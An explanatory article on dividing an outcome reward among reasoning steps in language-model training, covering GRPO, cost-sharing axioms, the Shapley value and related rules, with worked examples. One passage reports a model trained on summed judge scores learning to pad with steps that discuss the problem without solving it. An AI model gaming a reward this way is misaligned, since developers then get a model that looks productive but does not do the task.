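# Cost-sharing axioms and the division of outcome rewards among reasoning steps

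## What does it mean to divide one reward among many reasoning steps?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each part of a long process contributed to its result. It comes up in training language models because developers often let a model write a long chain of reasoning, check only the final answer, and adjust the model based on that check. The chain may contain a good idea, a slip, a correction and some padding, but all of them receive the same reward. Some training methods therefore split the reward among the steps of the chain, where a step is a line, a sentence or some other segment of the text. Several of these methods take their formula from cost-sharing theory, a branch of game theory that divides a joint cost or gain among the parties according to stated axioms.

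In 1961, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, asked "how to distribute the credit of success among the multitude of decisions involved" (quoted in *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025). He imagined a machine that wins a chess game after a million internal decisions, and asked whether each decision could get a millionth of the credit. He answered that equal division works when the decisions are nearly independent, but that machines whose decisions are nearly independent can't solve much.

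### How a model learns from an outcome reward

Training runs in rounds. In each round, the model writes several responses to a problem, one token (a word fragment) at a time. A checker gives each finished response a single score, called an outcome reward, such as 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. An update then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the better responses more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. The next round starts from the adjusted model.

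Four definitions make this exact. The *policy* is the model seen as a probability distribution over what to write next. The probability of a whole response y to a problem x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it:

π(y | x) = ∏ₜ π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The *expected value* of an unfinished response s is the average outcome reward R if the policy completes it from there:

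V(s) = E[R | s]

If three of every ten completions from some point reach the right answer, the value at that point is 0.3. The *advantage* of writing a next is the change it makes to that average:

A(s, a) = E[R | s, a] − V(s)

A line that lifts the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5 has an advantage of 0.2. Last comes the *policy gradient*, the direction in which to move the parameters θ so as to raise J, the expected outcome reward:

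∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction that makes token aₜ more likely in its context, and the advantage multiplies it. A positive advantage raises the token's probability, a negative one lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged. Assigning credit means choosing this multiplier, and since nobody knows the true advantages, every method has to estimate them.

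### One number for the whole chain

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used method with a very cheap estimate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a way to avoid training a second model, about as large as the policy, to predict values. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same problem and compares each response i with the rest:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

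Suppose two responses out of eight are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Every token in response i then gets the same Aᵢ. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives this from the formula above. Because there is one reward at the end and one group average for all positions, the estimate doesn't depend on a token's position. GRPO therefore provides information about which responses were good, but not about which parts of them were. If a response sets a problem up well but makes a mistake in its last line, GRPO lowers the probability of every line.

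This matters more for longer responses. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts a typical response at about 500 tokens for school-level arithmetic and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) supposes that a response's advantage is a sum of contributions, one from each token. Each token's update then includes the contributions of all the other tokens as well as its own. If 10,000 tokens made independent contributions of similar size, the combined contribution of the others would vary about 100 times as widely as the token's own.

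Not all of that surplus is noise, since an early line can help a later one succeed. The noise also tends to cancel over many samples, which is why GRPO works at all. The practical question is whether finer credit improves training enough to justify the extra computation, and the best recent test is discouraging. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut each response into six segments, sampled four completions from each cut to estimate the value there, and credited each segment with the change in value across it. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this beat plain GRPO by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates. But the extra completions used 91% of the tokens generated. With equal token budgets, plain GRPO made 584 updates while the segment method made only 50 and finished 14.3 points behind. With equal training time, the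 segment method was still 7.8 points behind. Responses in that experiment ran to 380 tokens at most, and uniform credit should do the least harm in short responses, so the result doesn't settle whether finer credit would help in responses of 20,000 tokens.

### A judge's score and a share of the outcome

There are two quite different ways to give steps their own numbers, and the literature often files both under "process rewards" or "dense rewards".

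One approach is to score each step individually. This score, called a process reward, commonly comes from a separate model, a process reward model, that assesses whether the step is sound. Cheng and colleagues explain that developers train these models on human labels of individual steps or on estimates from sampled completions. The scores add information that the outcome reward does not contain, but they also introduce the model's own mistakes.

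The other way is to start from the outcome reward and divide it among the steps. A formula that does this is a sharing rule, and each step's part is its share. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) does something similar with tokens. It reweights GRPO's advantage for each token, then rescales the weights so that the total credit stays the same. The checker's verdict on the final answer still determines whether the response as a whole gains or loses.

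The difference shows up in the totals. A judge might score the four steps of a chain 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, which makes 2.8, although the final answer is wrong and the outcome reward is 0. Nothing ties the sum to the result, and a model can push it up by writing more of whatever the judge likes. Cheng and colleagues saw this happen: when they trained on the sum of a judge's scores, the model drifted towards steps that talked about the problem and stopped solving it. Shares of a reward of 0 have to add up to 0, however many steps the model writes. (Individual shares can still be positive, so long as others are negative.)

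Sampled completions can serve either purpose, which is one source of the muddle. The fraction of completions that succeed from a given point estimates the value V there. If a developer uses that fraction itself as the step's score, it behaves like a judge's mark, and a long chain collects many of them. If the developer uses the change in value across the step, as Singh and colleagues did, the intermediate values cancel in the sum:

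(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (R − Vₙ₋₁) = R − V₀

These value differences are shares of a fixed total, which is the outcome reward minus the model's chance of success before it wrote anything.

### Three places for a share in the update

To train a model with a list of shares, somebody has to decide which share multiplies which step's gradient. For example, a model is asked how much two adults and three children pay if an adult ticket costs 12 dollars and a child's ticket costs half as much. It writes four steps, one of them wrong, and reaches the right answer, so the outcome reward is 1. Suppose a sharing rule divides that reward into 0.3, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.8. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the average reward for simplicity.

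| Step | Share | Full return | Reward-to-go | Own-share weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A child's ticket costs 6. | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 2. Two adults pay 24. | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3. Three children pay 16. | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 4. No, 3 × 6 is 18, so the total is 42. | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With the *full return*, every step's multiplier is the sum of all the shares, which equals the outcome reward. The division therefore has no effect, and the update is the same as in GRPO.

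With *reward-to-go*, a step's multiplier is its own share plus the shares of all later steps. The usual argument for it comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, where rewards arrive at different times. *Extra Material*, from OpenAI's introductory course, proves that a policy gradient need not reinforce an action for rewards that came before it. *DeepSeekMath* used the same scheme with a judge's scores, giving each token the sum of the normalized scores from that token to the end of the response.

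With *own-share weighting*, a step's multiplier is its own share alone. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training models on long tasks with many actions, has this form. It keeps GRPO's reward and within-group comparison but replaces the single multiplier with a separate one for each step. Singh and colleagues also credit each segment with its own value difference, which they add to GRPO's uniform advantage.

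The schemes differ at step 3, which contains the error and has a negative share. Own-share weighting makes the error less likely next time, while reward-to-go makes it more likely, because it also counts the correction that follows, whose positive share outweighs the error's negative share. Both schemes use the same division of the reward, but the choice between them can even change the training objective.

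### Three towns and a waterworks

The sharing rules come from a different field. In *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982) consider three neighbouring towns that need more water. Each town can build its own supply, or they can build one together. Town B lies between towns A and C, and A and C save nothing by building as a pair.

| Who builds together | Cost (million dollars) |
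|---|---|
| A alone | 6.5 |
| B alone | 4.2 |
| C alone | 1.5 |
| A and B | 10.3 |
| B and C | 5.3 |
| A and C | 8.0 |
| A, B and C | 10.6 |

Three separate systems would cost 12.2 million, so a joint one saves 1.6 million. But if the towns divide the joint cost by population or by water use, Town A pays more than the 6.5 million it would spend alone. It has 100,000 of the 150,000 inhabitants, so it would pay 7.07 million by population, and it would pay 7.42 million by water use. Neither method accounts for what the towns could do without one another.

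The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, uses exactly that information. In an imagined sequence, the towns join the project one at a time, and each pays the cost that its arrival adds. If A comes first, it pays 6.5 million; B then adds 3.8 million and C only 0.3 million. In the reverse order, C pays 1.5 million, B 3.8 million and A 5.3 million. Towns pay less when they join late, so the rule averages each town's payment over all six orders. A then pays 6.03 million, B 3.53 million and C 1.03 million. These payments add up to 10.6 million, and each town pays less than it would alone.

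It is not the only defensible division. IIASA's *Sharing Costs Fairly* (1981), a guide for officials to the same research from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, says that cost allocation has no correct answer. Young and colleagues compare several rules and conclude that none is best in every situation. The theory gives people a way to argue about the choice by writing down as axioms what a fair division must satisfy, then seeing which rules satisfy them. Applying the theory also takes a lot of information. The researchers applied their methods to 18 municipalities in southern Sweden, which have 262,143 possible groupings, and merged them into six blocks to make the work feasible. Even a short chain of 18 reasoning steps has the same number of possible groupings.

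When the analogy is applied to training, the steps are the towns and the outcome reward is the bill (or the saving). A step's share depends on what it adds to different combinations of the other steps. Zhang counts 69 papers on credit assignment for language models between January 2024 and July 2026, and some of them use the Shapley value to divide the reward.

But Young and colleagues write that an allocation should be equitable to secure the cooperation of those who pay, since a town that feels cheated can leave and build its own waterworks. That reason doesn't apply to reasoning steps, because they aren't separate parties whose cooperation is needed. One model writes them all in order, each with the earlier ones in view, and the developer wants a better model whether or not the reward is divided fairly. Do axioms designed for splitting a bill among towns also tell a developer how to divide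 a reward among steps?

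## What do the cost-sharing axioms require, and which rules satisfy them?

The theory starts from a table like the one for the waterworks, with a number for every group that could form. Let N be the set of all n players (towns, firms, telephone users), and let v(S) be the cost, or the gain, when only the players in S take part. Game theorists call S a coalition and the table v a game, and set the value of the empty coalition to zero. A sharing rule φ uses the table to assign each player i a share φᵢ(v).

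Four axioms single out the Shapley value. Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii (2017), in *Statistical Cost Sharing*, state them in roughly this form:

- *Budget balance*: the shares add up to the total, so Σᵢ φᵢ(v) = v(N). Other literatures call this efficiency or completeness.
- *Dummy*: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
- *Symmetry*: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
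- *Additivity*: φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w) for any two games v and w with the same players.

Shapley's list had only three axioms, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* records, because one of them covers both budget balance and the requirement that a player who never changes the value of any group gets zero. It says that if a group T satisfies v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every S, the members of T must share exactly v(T). Setting T = N gives budget balance. If player i never changes the value of any group, the condition also holds when T is everyone except i, so the other players share the whole total and i gets zero.

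Unlike the other axioms, additivity compares the divisions of different games. If the towns' bill has one part for pipes and one for pumps, additivity requires each town to pay the same total whether the accountant divides the two parts separately or divides the combined bill. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, defend the axiom on this ground and add that it preserves any linear structure in the costs. Both are good reasons for an accountant to use additivity, but they have little to do with fairness.

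The rule that satisfies all four axioms is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S without i. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to S. The first is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For the three towns, this is the average over six orders that gave A a bill of 6.03 million.

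### Why only one rule survives

The uniqueness proof begins by splitting the game into dividends. The dividend c(R) of a coalition R is the part of its value that appears only when all its members are present:

c(R) = v(R) − Σ c(T), summed over every smaller coalition T inside R

In the waterworks, each town's own dividend is what it would pay alone, which is 6.5 million for A, 4.2 million for B and 1.5 million for C. A and B pay 10.3 million together, 0.4 million less than their separate costs, so their dividend is −0.4 million. The dividend is also −0.4 million for B and C, and it is 0 for A and C. These six dividends add up to 11.4 million, but the full project costs 10.6 million, so the dividend for all three towns is −0.8 million, a saving that no pair can obtain without the third town.

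Any game is therefore a sum of simple games, one for each coalition R, in which a coalition has the value c(R) if it contains all of R and zero otherwise. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, credits this decomposition to Shapley. The axioms leave no freedom in dividing a simple game. Players outside R never change anything, so the dummy axiom gives them zero. Players inside R are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and budget balance makes those shares add up to c(R). Each member of R gets c(R)/|R|. Additivity then puts the pieces back together:

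φᵢ(v) = Σ c(R)/|R|, summed over every R that contains i

So at most one rule can satisfy the axioms, and the Shapley value does. If the players arrive in a random order, the dividend c(R) appears when the last member of R arrives, and each member is equally likely to be last. The average marginal contribution therefore also gives each of them c(R)/|R|. Town A again pays 6.03 million, which is its own cost of 6.5 million, minus half of the saving it makes with B, minus a third of the saving that needs all three towns.

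Dubey (2024), in *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value*, derives the same division more concretely. Dubey proves that any game has the same costs as some set of facilities, each with a fixed cost and a fixed list of users, where a coalition pays for every facility that any of its members uses. Splitting each facility's cost equally among its users gives the Shapley value. For the waterworks, A, B and C would have private facilities costing 5.3, 2.6 and 0.3 million. A and B would share one costing 1.2 million, B and C another costing 1.2 million, and A and C one costing 0.8 million. All three would share a subsidy of 0.8 million. Dubey put problems of this kind to high school students, fashion designers, actors and politicians, and reports that they all split the costs this way. That is decent evidence for equal splitting when the facilities exist, but weaker evidence here,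 because the facilities are hypothetical and one has a negative cost.

Dubey also recovers Shapley's assumption that only the coalition values may affect the division, which Shapley stated in a 1951 working paper and left implicit two years later. If two projects have the same table of costs, their players get the same shares, even if the engineering behind the costs differs.

### What changes when an axiom goes

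Each of the four axioms excludes rules that the other three would allow. The table applies five rules to the waterworks. Each of the last four breaks one axiom, either with these towns' costs or with some other set of costs.

| Rule | Axiom it breaks | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | none | 6.03 | 3.53 | 1.03 | 10.6 |
| Average marginal contribution, every coalition weighted equally | budget balance | 6.10 | 3.60 | 1.10 | 10.8 |
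| Equal split | dummy | 3.53 | 3.53 | 3.53 | 10.6 |
| Marginal contribution in the fixed order A, B, C | symmetry | 6.50 | 3.80 | 0.30 | 10.6 |
| In proportion to what each town would pay alone | additivity | 5.65 | 3.65 | 1.30 | 10.6 |

The second rule, which game theorists call the Banzhaf value, collects 0.2 million too much. The equal split charges Town C more than twice what it would pay for its own supply. The last rule ignores what it would cost to supply any two towns together, though many organizations use something like it.

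Symmetry is the axiom to watch when the players are reasoning steps, because a chain already has an order. Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, traced what each of Shapley's axioms contributes. Suppose one keeps the other three axioms and adds a mild condition, that a player who never lowers the value of any coalition can't get a negative share. The rules that remain are the *random-order values*. Choose any probability p(π) for each order π of the players, then average the marginal contributions with those probabilities:

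φᵢ(v) = Σ p(π) × [ v(i and all players before i in π) − v(all players before i in π) ]

The Shapley value is the random-order value in which every order has the same probability. The fixed order in the table gives one order probability 1. Both divide the same dividends and differ only in who gets them. A random-order value gives each member of R a fraction of c(R) equal to the probability that this member arrives last. With the order A, B, C, C gets the whole saving of 0.8 million and the whole saving that B and C make together, because C comes last. Without symmetry, the axioms still require a division based on marginal contributions, but they do not determine which order to use.

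Young went the other way and kept symmetry while removing additivity and dummy. In their place Young put one condition, *strong monotonicity*. If player i's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in game v as in game w, then i's share must be at least as large in v as in w. The Shapley value is the only rule that combines this with symmetry and budget balance. (Young published a version of the result in 1985, which is the date most of the literature gives.)

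If i's marginal contributions are the same in two games, strong monotonicity applies in both directions, so i's share is also the same. A dummy player's marginal contributions are the same as in a game where every coalition has value zero. Symmetry and budget balance give everyone nothing in that game, so the dummy also gets nothing. For other games, Young starts from a game that treats all players alike and subtracts terms, each belonging to a single coalition. Removing a term whose coalition excludes i doesn't change i's marginal contributions, so i's share is the same as in the simpler game that remains, where the shares are already known. This determines the share of every player except those who belong to all the coalitions involved. Those players are interchangeable, so they split the remainder equally.

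This is a better case for the Shapley value than the original one. A developer or an accountant who doubts additivity can still accept that a player who contributes more should never get less. But the condition is stronger than it sounds, because it makes a player's share depend only on that player's own contributions. Young points out that additivity and dummy together already implied this. If player i contributes the same amounts in games v and w, then i is a dummy in the difference between them and gets nothing from it.

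### The core

None of these axioms prevents a group from paying more than it would pay on its own. That is the subject of the *core*, the set of divisions that satisfy

Σ xᵢ over all players = v(N), and Σ xᵢ over the players in S ≤ v(S) for every coalition S

where xᵢ is what player i pays and v gives costs. In a division outside the core, some group would save money by leaving. The core may contain many divisions, exactly one, or none.

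The Shapley value can fall outside the core when the core isn't empty. Suppose instead that each town in the waterworks example would pay 6 million alone, and that town A's site has room for one neighbour at no extra cost, but not for two. A and B together then pay 6 million, as do A and C, while B and C together pay 12 million and all three also pay 12 million. Averaging over the six orders, A pays 2 million and B and C pay 5 million each. A and B therefore pay 7 million between them, though they could build their own system for 6 million. The only division in the core charges A nothing and B and C 6 million each, because A can always turn to the other neighbour, which leaves B and C with no bargaining power. The Shapley value charges B less than 6 million because B adds no cost when it joins right after A, and the same is true of C. It doesn't require that every pair pay no more than it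 would alone.

This conflict can't occur in a large class of problems, those with submodular cost functions. Balkanski and colleagues call a cost function submodular if the cost a player adds never rises as the coalition it joins grows. For such functions, charging players their marginal contributions in any single order gives a division in the core. The Shapley value is an average of those divisions, so it is also in the core. The original waterworks has a submodular cost function. For example, Town C adds 1.5 million alone, 1.1 million when joining B and 0.3 million when joining both other towns. The modified waterworks does not, because B adds nothing when it joins A but 6 million when it joins A and C.

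Some rules always choose a division in the core if there is one. The best known is the nucleolus, which makes the worst-off coalition as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. But unlike the Shapley value, it can reduce somebody's allocation when the total to be distributed rises and every smaller coalition's value stays the same. Young cites an example of this by Nimrod Megiddo.

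### Players who want different amounts

So far a player could only be in or out, but most customers choose a quantity, such as litres of water or minutes of telephone calls. Let player i demand qᵢ, and let C(q₁, …, qₙ) be the cost of meeting all the demands. Budget balance now means that the shares add up to this cost. A player whose demand never affects the cost pays nothing. If the cost function is the sum of two others, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares under the two.

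Sun and Sundararajan prove that if the total cost is a sum of separate costs, each depending on one player's demand, these requirements make each player pay the cost of their own demand. Rules that meet these requirements can differ only when the cost depends on several demands jointly.

For joint costs, additivity and dummy reduce the choice to a choice of path. Imagine that production starts at zero and grows until it meets every demand. Along the way, each player pays the current marginal cost of their own growing quantity. If γ(t) is the vector of quantities at time t, which runs from 0 to 1, player i pays

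xᵢ = ∫ ∂ᵢC(γ(t)) γᵢ′(t) dt

where ∂ᵢC is the cost of slightly more for player i and γᵢ′ is the speed at which i's quantity grows. The payments always add up to the total, whatever the path. Sun and Sundararajan cite a theorem that every cost-sharing rule with additivity and dummy has this form, with either one path or an average over several. Kamble and Walrand (2018), in *Monotonic Preference Aggregation Mechanisms for Buying a Shareable Resource*, describe the three best-known rules as paths:

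- *Aumann-Shapley* increases all quantities in proportion to the demands, so that everyone reaches their demand at the same moment.
- *Shapley-Shubik* increases one player's quantity from zero to the full demand, then the next player's, and averages over all orders. This is the ordinary Shapley value of the game in which a coalition's value is the cost of its members' demands alone.
- *Serial cost sharing* increases all quantities at the same speed and stops each one when it reaches its demand.

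Suppose two players share a facility with cost C = (q₁ + q₂)³, where q₁ = 1 and q₂ = 3 are the units they demand. The total cost is 4³ = 64. The cost of an additional unit rises steeply with total demand, as on a congested road.

Under Aumann-Shapley, the marginal cost a fraction t of the way to the full quantities is 3 × (4t)² = 48t², which averages 16 as t goes from 0 to 1. Each unit therefore costs 16, and the players pay 16 and 48. Under Shapley-Shubik, player 1 would pay 1 when going first and 64 − 27 = 37 when going second. Player 1 pays the average, 19, and player 2 pays the remaining 45. Under serial sharing, both quantities first grow to 1, which costs 2³ = 8, and the players split that equally. Player 2 then continues alone and pays the remaining 56, so the payments are 4 and 60.

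All three divisions satisfy budget balance, dummy and additivity, and all three rules treat the players alike apart from their demands. Player 1's bill still ranges from 4 to 19. (The core is no help here. Player 1 would pay 1 alone and player 2 would pay 27, so no division of 64 satisfies both limits.)

### The axioms that separate the three rules

Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 1999, worked out which further axioms lead to which rule. They consider four:

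- *Scale invariance*: changing the units of one player's good, say from litres to gallons, changes nobody's payment.
- *Demand monotonicity*: a player who demands more, while the others' demands stay the same, doesn't pay less.
- *Average cost*: if the cost depends only on the sum of the demands, everyone pays the same price per unit.
- *Upper bound*: under the same condition, no player pays more than the total would be if everyone demanded that player's amount.

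| Rule | Payments for demands 1 and 3 | Scale invariance | Demand monotonicity | Average cost | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann-Shapley | 16 and 48 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Shapley-Shubik | 19 and 45 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Serial | 4 and 60 | no | yes | no | yes |

Among the rules that satisfy additivity and dummy, only Aumann-Shapley also satisfies scale invariance and average cost, and only serial sharing also satisfies demand monotonicity and the upper bound. The random-order values are the rules that add scale invariance and demand monotonicity, and Shapley-Shubik is the only one of them that is also symmetric. Friedman and Moulin show that no other combination of scale invariance, average cost, demand monotonicity and the upper bound is compatible with additivity and dummy. For example, no rule that satisfies additivity and dummy can satisfy both average cost and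 demand monotonicity.

The cubic example shows some of the failures. Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik both charge player 1 more than 8, which would be the total cost if each player demanded 1 unit. Serial sharing depends on the units because it compares the sizes of the demands. If player 2's good is counted in packs of three, each player demands 1, so their quantities grow at the same speed throughout, and the serial payments change from 4 and 60 to 16 and 48.

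The Aumann-Shapley rule violates demand monotonicity for a different cost function, C = 16q₁q₂/(q₁ + q₂), which might be the cost of a link needed only when two users both have demand. With demands of 1 and 1, the total is 8 and each player pays 4. If player 1's demand rises to 3, the total rises to 12, but player 1's payment falls to 3 and player 2's rises to 9. A player who could choose their demand would therefore have a reason to inflate it.

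The Aumann-Shapley rule makes sense for setting unit prices. It comes from *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (Aumann and Shapley, 1968), which extended the Shapley value to games with a continuum of players, none of whom matters individually. Treating every tiny amount of a good as a player turns this value into a price per unit. Cornell University adopted such prices for its internal telephone bills. In 1982, *Allocation of Shared Costs* (Billera and Heath) and *Demand Compatible Equitable Cost Sharing Prices* (Mirman and Tauman) independently justified the prices by axioms about costs and quantities alone. Their central axiom apart from additivity and budget balance is that goods with the same effect on cost have the same price, so a manufacturer should charge the same for a red car as for a blue one. That is a sensible requirement for a price list. The rule also suits customers who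 can divide their orders, because *Aumann-Shapley Pricing* proves that, for goods in whole units, it is the only rule with additivity and dummy under which nobody gains by splitting or merging demands.

Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984), in *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems*, give an example where the obvious alternative, charging each destination for its own deliveries, divides the cost badly. Two depots hold 20 units each, and two destinations need 20 units each. Shipping a unit from the first depot costs 10 to destination 1 and 15 to destination 2. From the second depot it costs 1,000 and 1,500. The cheapest plan supplies destination 1 from the second depot and destination 2 from the first, for a total of 20,300. If each destination pays for its own deliveries, destination 1 pays 20,000 and destination 2 pays 300, although destination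 1 is cheaper to reach from both depots. The Aumann-Shapley formula gives prices of 505 and 510 per unit. Over the first half of the path from zero to full demand, the first depot can supply both destinations. After that, each additional unit for either destination requires another unit from the expensive depot.

Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, dropped budget balance but kept the other axioms. The rules that satisfy these axioms average the marginal cost along the same proportional path, but with any weights. Equal weights give Aumann-Shapley prices. Putting all the weight at the end of the path gives marginal cost prices, which are 48 per unit in the cubic example. Those prices collect 192 for a facility that costs 64, but they show a customer what one more unit would add to the total cost, which the balanced price of 16 does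 not.

Moulin and Shenker (1992), in *Serial Cost Sharing*, argue for serial sharing from how players behave when they choose their own demands and additional output becomes more expensive. With n players, as with two, the smallest demander pays 1/n of what n such demands would cost. The remaining players each pay that amount plus an equal share of the next increase in cost, and so on. A small demander's bill therefore doesn't depend on how much the larger demanders want. If player 2 raises the demand from 3 to 5 in the cubic example, the total cost rises from 64 to 216. Player 1's payment rises from 16 to 36 under Aumann-Shapley and from 19 to 46 under Shapley-Shubik, but stays at 4 under serial sharing. Moulin and Shenker prove that for players with ordinary preferences the resulting game has a single equilibrium, from which no group can gain by deviating together, and that no other smooth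 rule guarantees a single equilibrium for all such preferences.

So each rule has its own uniqueness theorem, and the theorems don't conflict because they start from different axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods, many of them borrowing these rules, that divide an AI model's prediction among its inputs. It reaches the same conclusion: when two methods disagree, which one is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers.

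These theorems apply only to rules that must work for all cost functions, or all games, at once. Sun and Sundararajan point out that if the cost function is already known, several rules may satisfy the axioms on that function alone. When marginal costs are rising, for example, Aumann-Shapley also satisfies the axioms that normally single out Shapley-Shubik. The cubic cost has rising marginal costs, so demand monotonicity is a reason to reject Aumann-Shapley's shares of 16 and 48 in favour of Shapley-Shubik's 19 and 45 only if the rule must also handle other cost functions.

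However, the three rules agree when each player either takes part or doesn't. Such a game can be extended to fractional participation by treating each fraction as the independent probability that a player takes part, and taking the expected coalition value. Sun and Sundararajan prove that Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik coincide on functions of this type, where both give the ordinary Shapley value. Serial sharing also gives the Shapley value, because all demands equal 1 and it therefore follows the same proportional path as Aumann-Shapley. The rules differ again when players have sizes that affect the total, for example if one reasoning step counts as 5 tokens and another as 500.

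## How can an ordered chain of reasoning be treated as a cost-sharing problem?

Engineers can calculate the coalition values for a waterworks by pricing the pipes and pumps that each group of towns would need. For a chain of reasoning, the only value available at the start is the reward for the finished response. A developer who wants to use a sharing rule must first decide what counts as a step, and then what the reward would be if some steps were missing. The theorems about sharing rules take both decisions as given, so they can't justify either one.

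### A chain of three steps

Suppose a model has to work out how many children are in a group of ten people who pay 84 dollars for tickets, which cost 12 dollars for an adult and 6 for a child. The model writes three steps and then the correct answer, 6.

1. Let x be the number of adults, so 12x + 6(10 − x) = 84.
2. Then 6x = 24, so x = 4.
3. Solving it again, x = 24/6 = 4.

Let v(S) be the probability that the model answers correctly when it is given the problem and only the steps in S, and then finishes the response itself. The numbers are made up.

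| Steps kept | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 2, or 3, or both | 0.4 |
| 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | 1 |
| all three | 1 |

With only the equation, the model still has to solve it. With only a solution, it knows that x is 4 but not whether x counts adults or children. The equation and either solution together are enough. Since the model succeeds one time in ten without any steps, the steps have 0.9 to share. (Subtracting 0.1 from every entry gives the empty coalition a value of zero, as the theory requires.)

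| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Value differences | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Equal division | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The Shapley value averages each step's contribution over all six possible orders. Step 1, the equation, adds 0.3 in the two orders where it comes first and 0.6 in the other four, so it gets 0.5. Steps 2 and 3, the two solutions, are interchangeable, so they get 0.2 each. Value differences use only the order in which the model wrote the steps. The equation raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.4, the first solution raises it to 1, and the second solution doesn't change it, so the steps get 0.3, 0.6 and 0.

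The last rule, leave-one-out, removes one step from the full chain and records the loss:

φᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

Leave-one-out tests whether the response would have worked without a given step, which is a natural way to assign credit. Each step is credited with the fall in the chance of success when only that step is removed. Removing step 1 lowers the chance by 0.6. Removing either solution alone doesn't lower it, because the other is still there, so neither gets credit, although removing both would lower the chance from 1 to 0.4. Leave-one-out satisfies the dummy, symmetry and additivity axioms but not budget balance, and here a third of the gain is not assigned to any step.

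### Where one step ends

Reasoning steps, unlike the towns in a cost-sharing problem, have no given boundaries, so the players have to be defined. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a method that trains language models on Shapley shares, defines them according to the length of the response. The players are tokens in very short responses, phrases identified by a grammatical parser in medium ones, and sentences in long ones.

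In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) look for places where the model could have gone a different way. They first split the text at generic markers such as line breaks. Then they repeatedly merge the neighbouring pair of segments with the lowest combined entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about its next tokens, until the number of segments is small enough. They use both markers and entropy because each has a weakness. Keywords such as "Wait" and "But" reflect how people divide an argument, while high entropy may only mean that the model was choosing between synonyms.

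The shares depend on how the text is split into steps. If the two solutions count as one step, the Shapley value gives 0.45 to the equation and 0.45 to the solutions, which received a total of 0.4 as separate steps. Under equal division, the solutions' combined share falls from 0.6 to 0.45. Value differences give them 0.6 either way, because the value at the point between them cancels when the differences are added.

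The Shapley axioms don't prevent a passage's total credit from changing when it is divided into more steps, since they only compare games with the same players. Symmetry gives a five-word line and a long paragraph equal credit if they have the same effect on every coalition. A developer who uses the Shapley value therefore influences how much credit a passage can get by choosing how finely to divide it.

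### Four meanings of a missing step

The simplest way to value a coalition of steps is to delete the other steps and score what is left. Cao and colleagues do this with a reward model, a network that predicts how much people would like a response. They keep the chosen units in their original order, replace the others with blank space, and record the score.

This only makes sense if the scorer reads the whole text. If a checker reads only the final answer, every coalition has a value of 1, including the empty one, because the ticket response still ends with 6 whichever steps one deletes. There is then nothing to share. If the line with the answer counts as a step, it takes the whole reward and the reasoning steps get zero. Nath, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues (2026) write in *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* that standard human-preference reward models can't properly score partial responses.

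Nath and colleagues train models to write text for product search, where a retrieval system can score a few words as easily as a full query. They still value only coalitions that are runs of neighbouring segments, because skipping the middle of a query could leave a fragment that distorts the score. This also saves a lot of computation, since a chain of 18 steps has 262,143 non-empty coalitions but only 171 runs. Capping the length of a run reduces the number further. A segment's share is the unweighted average of what it adds to each run it can extend.

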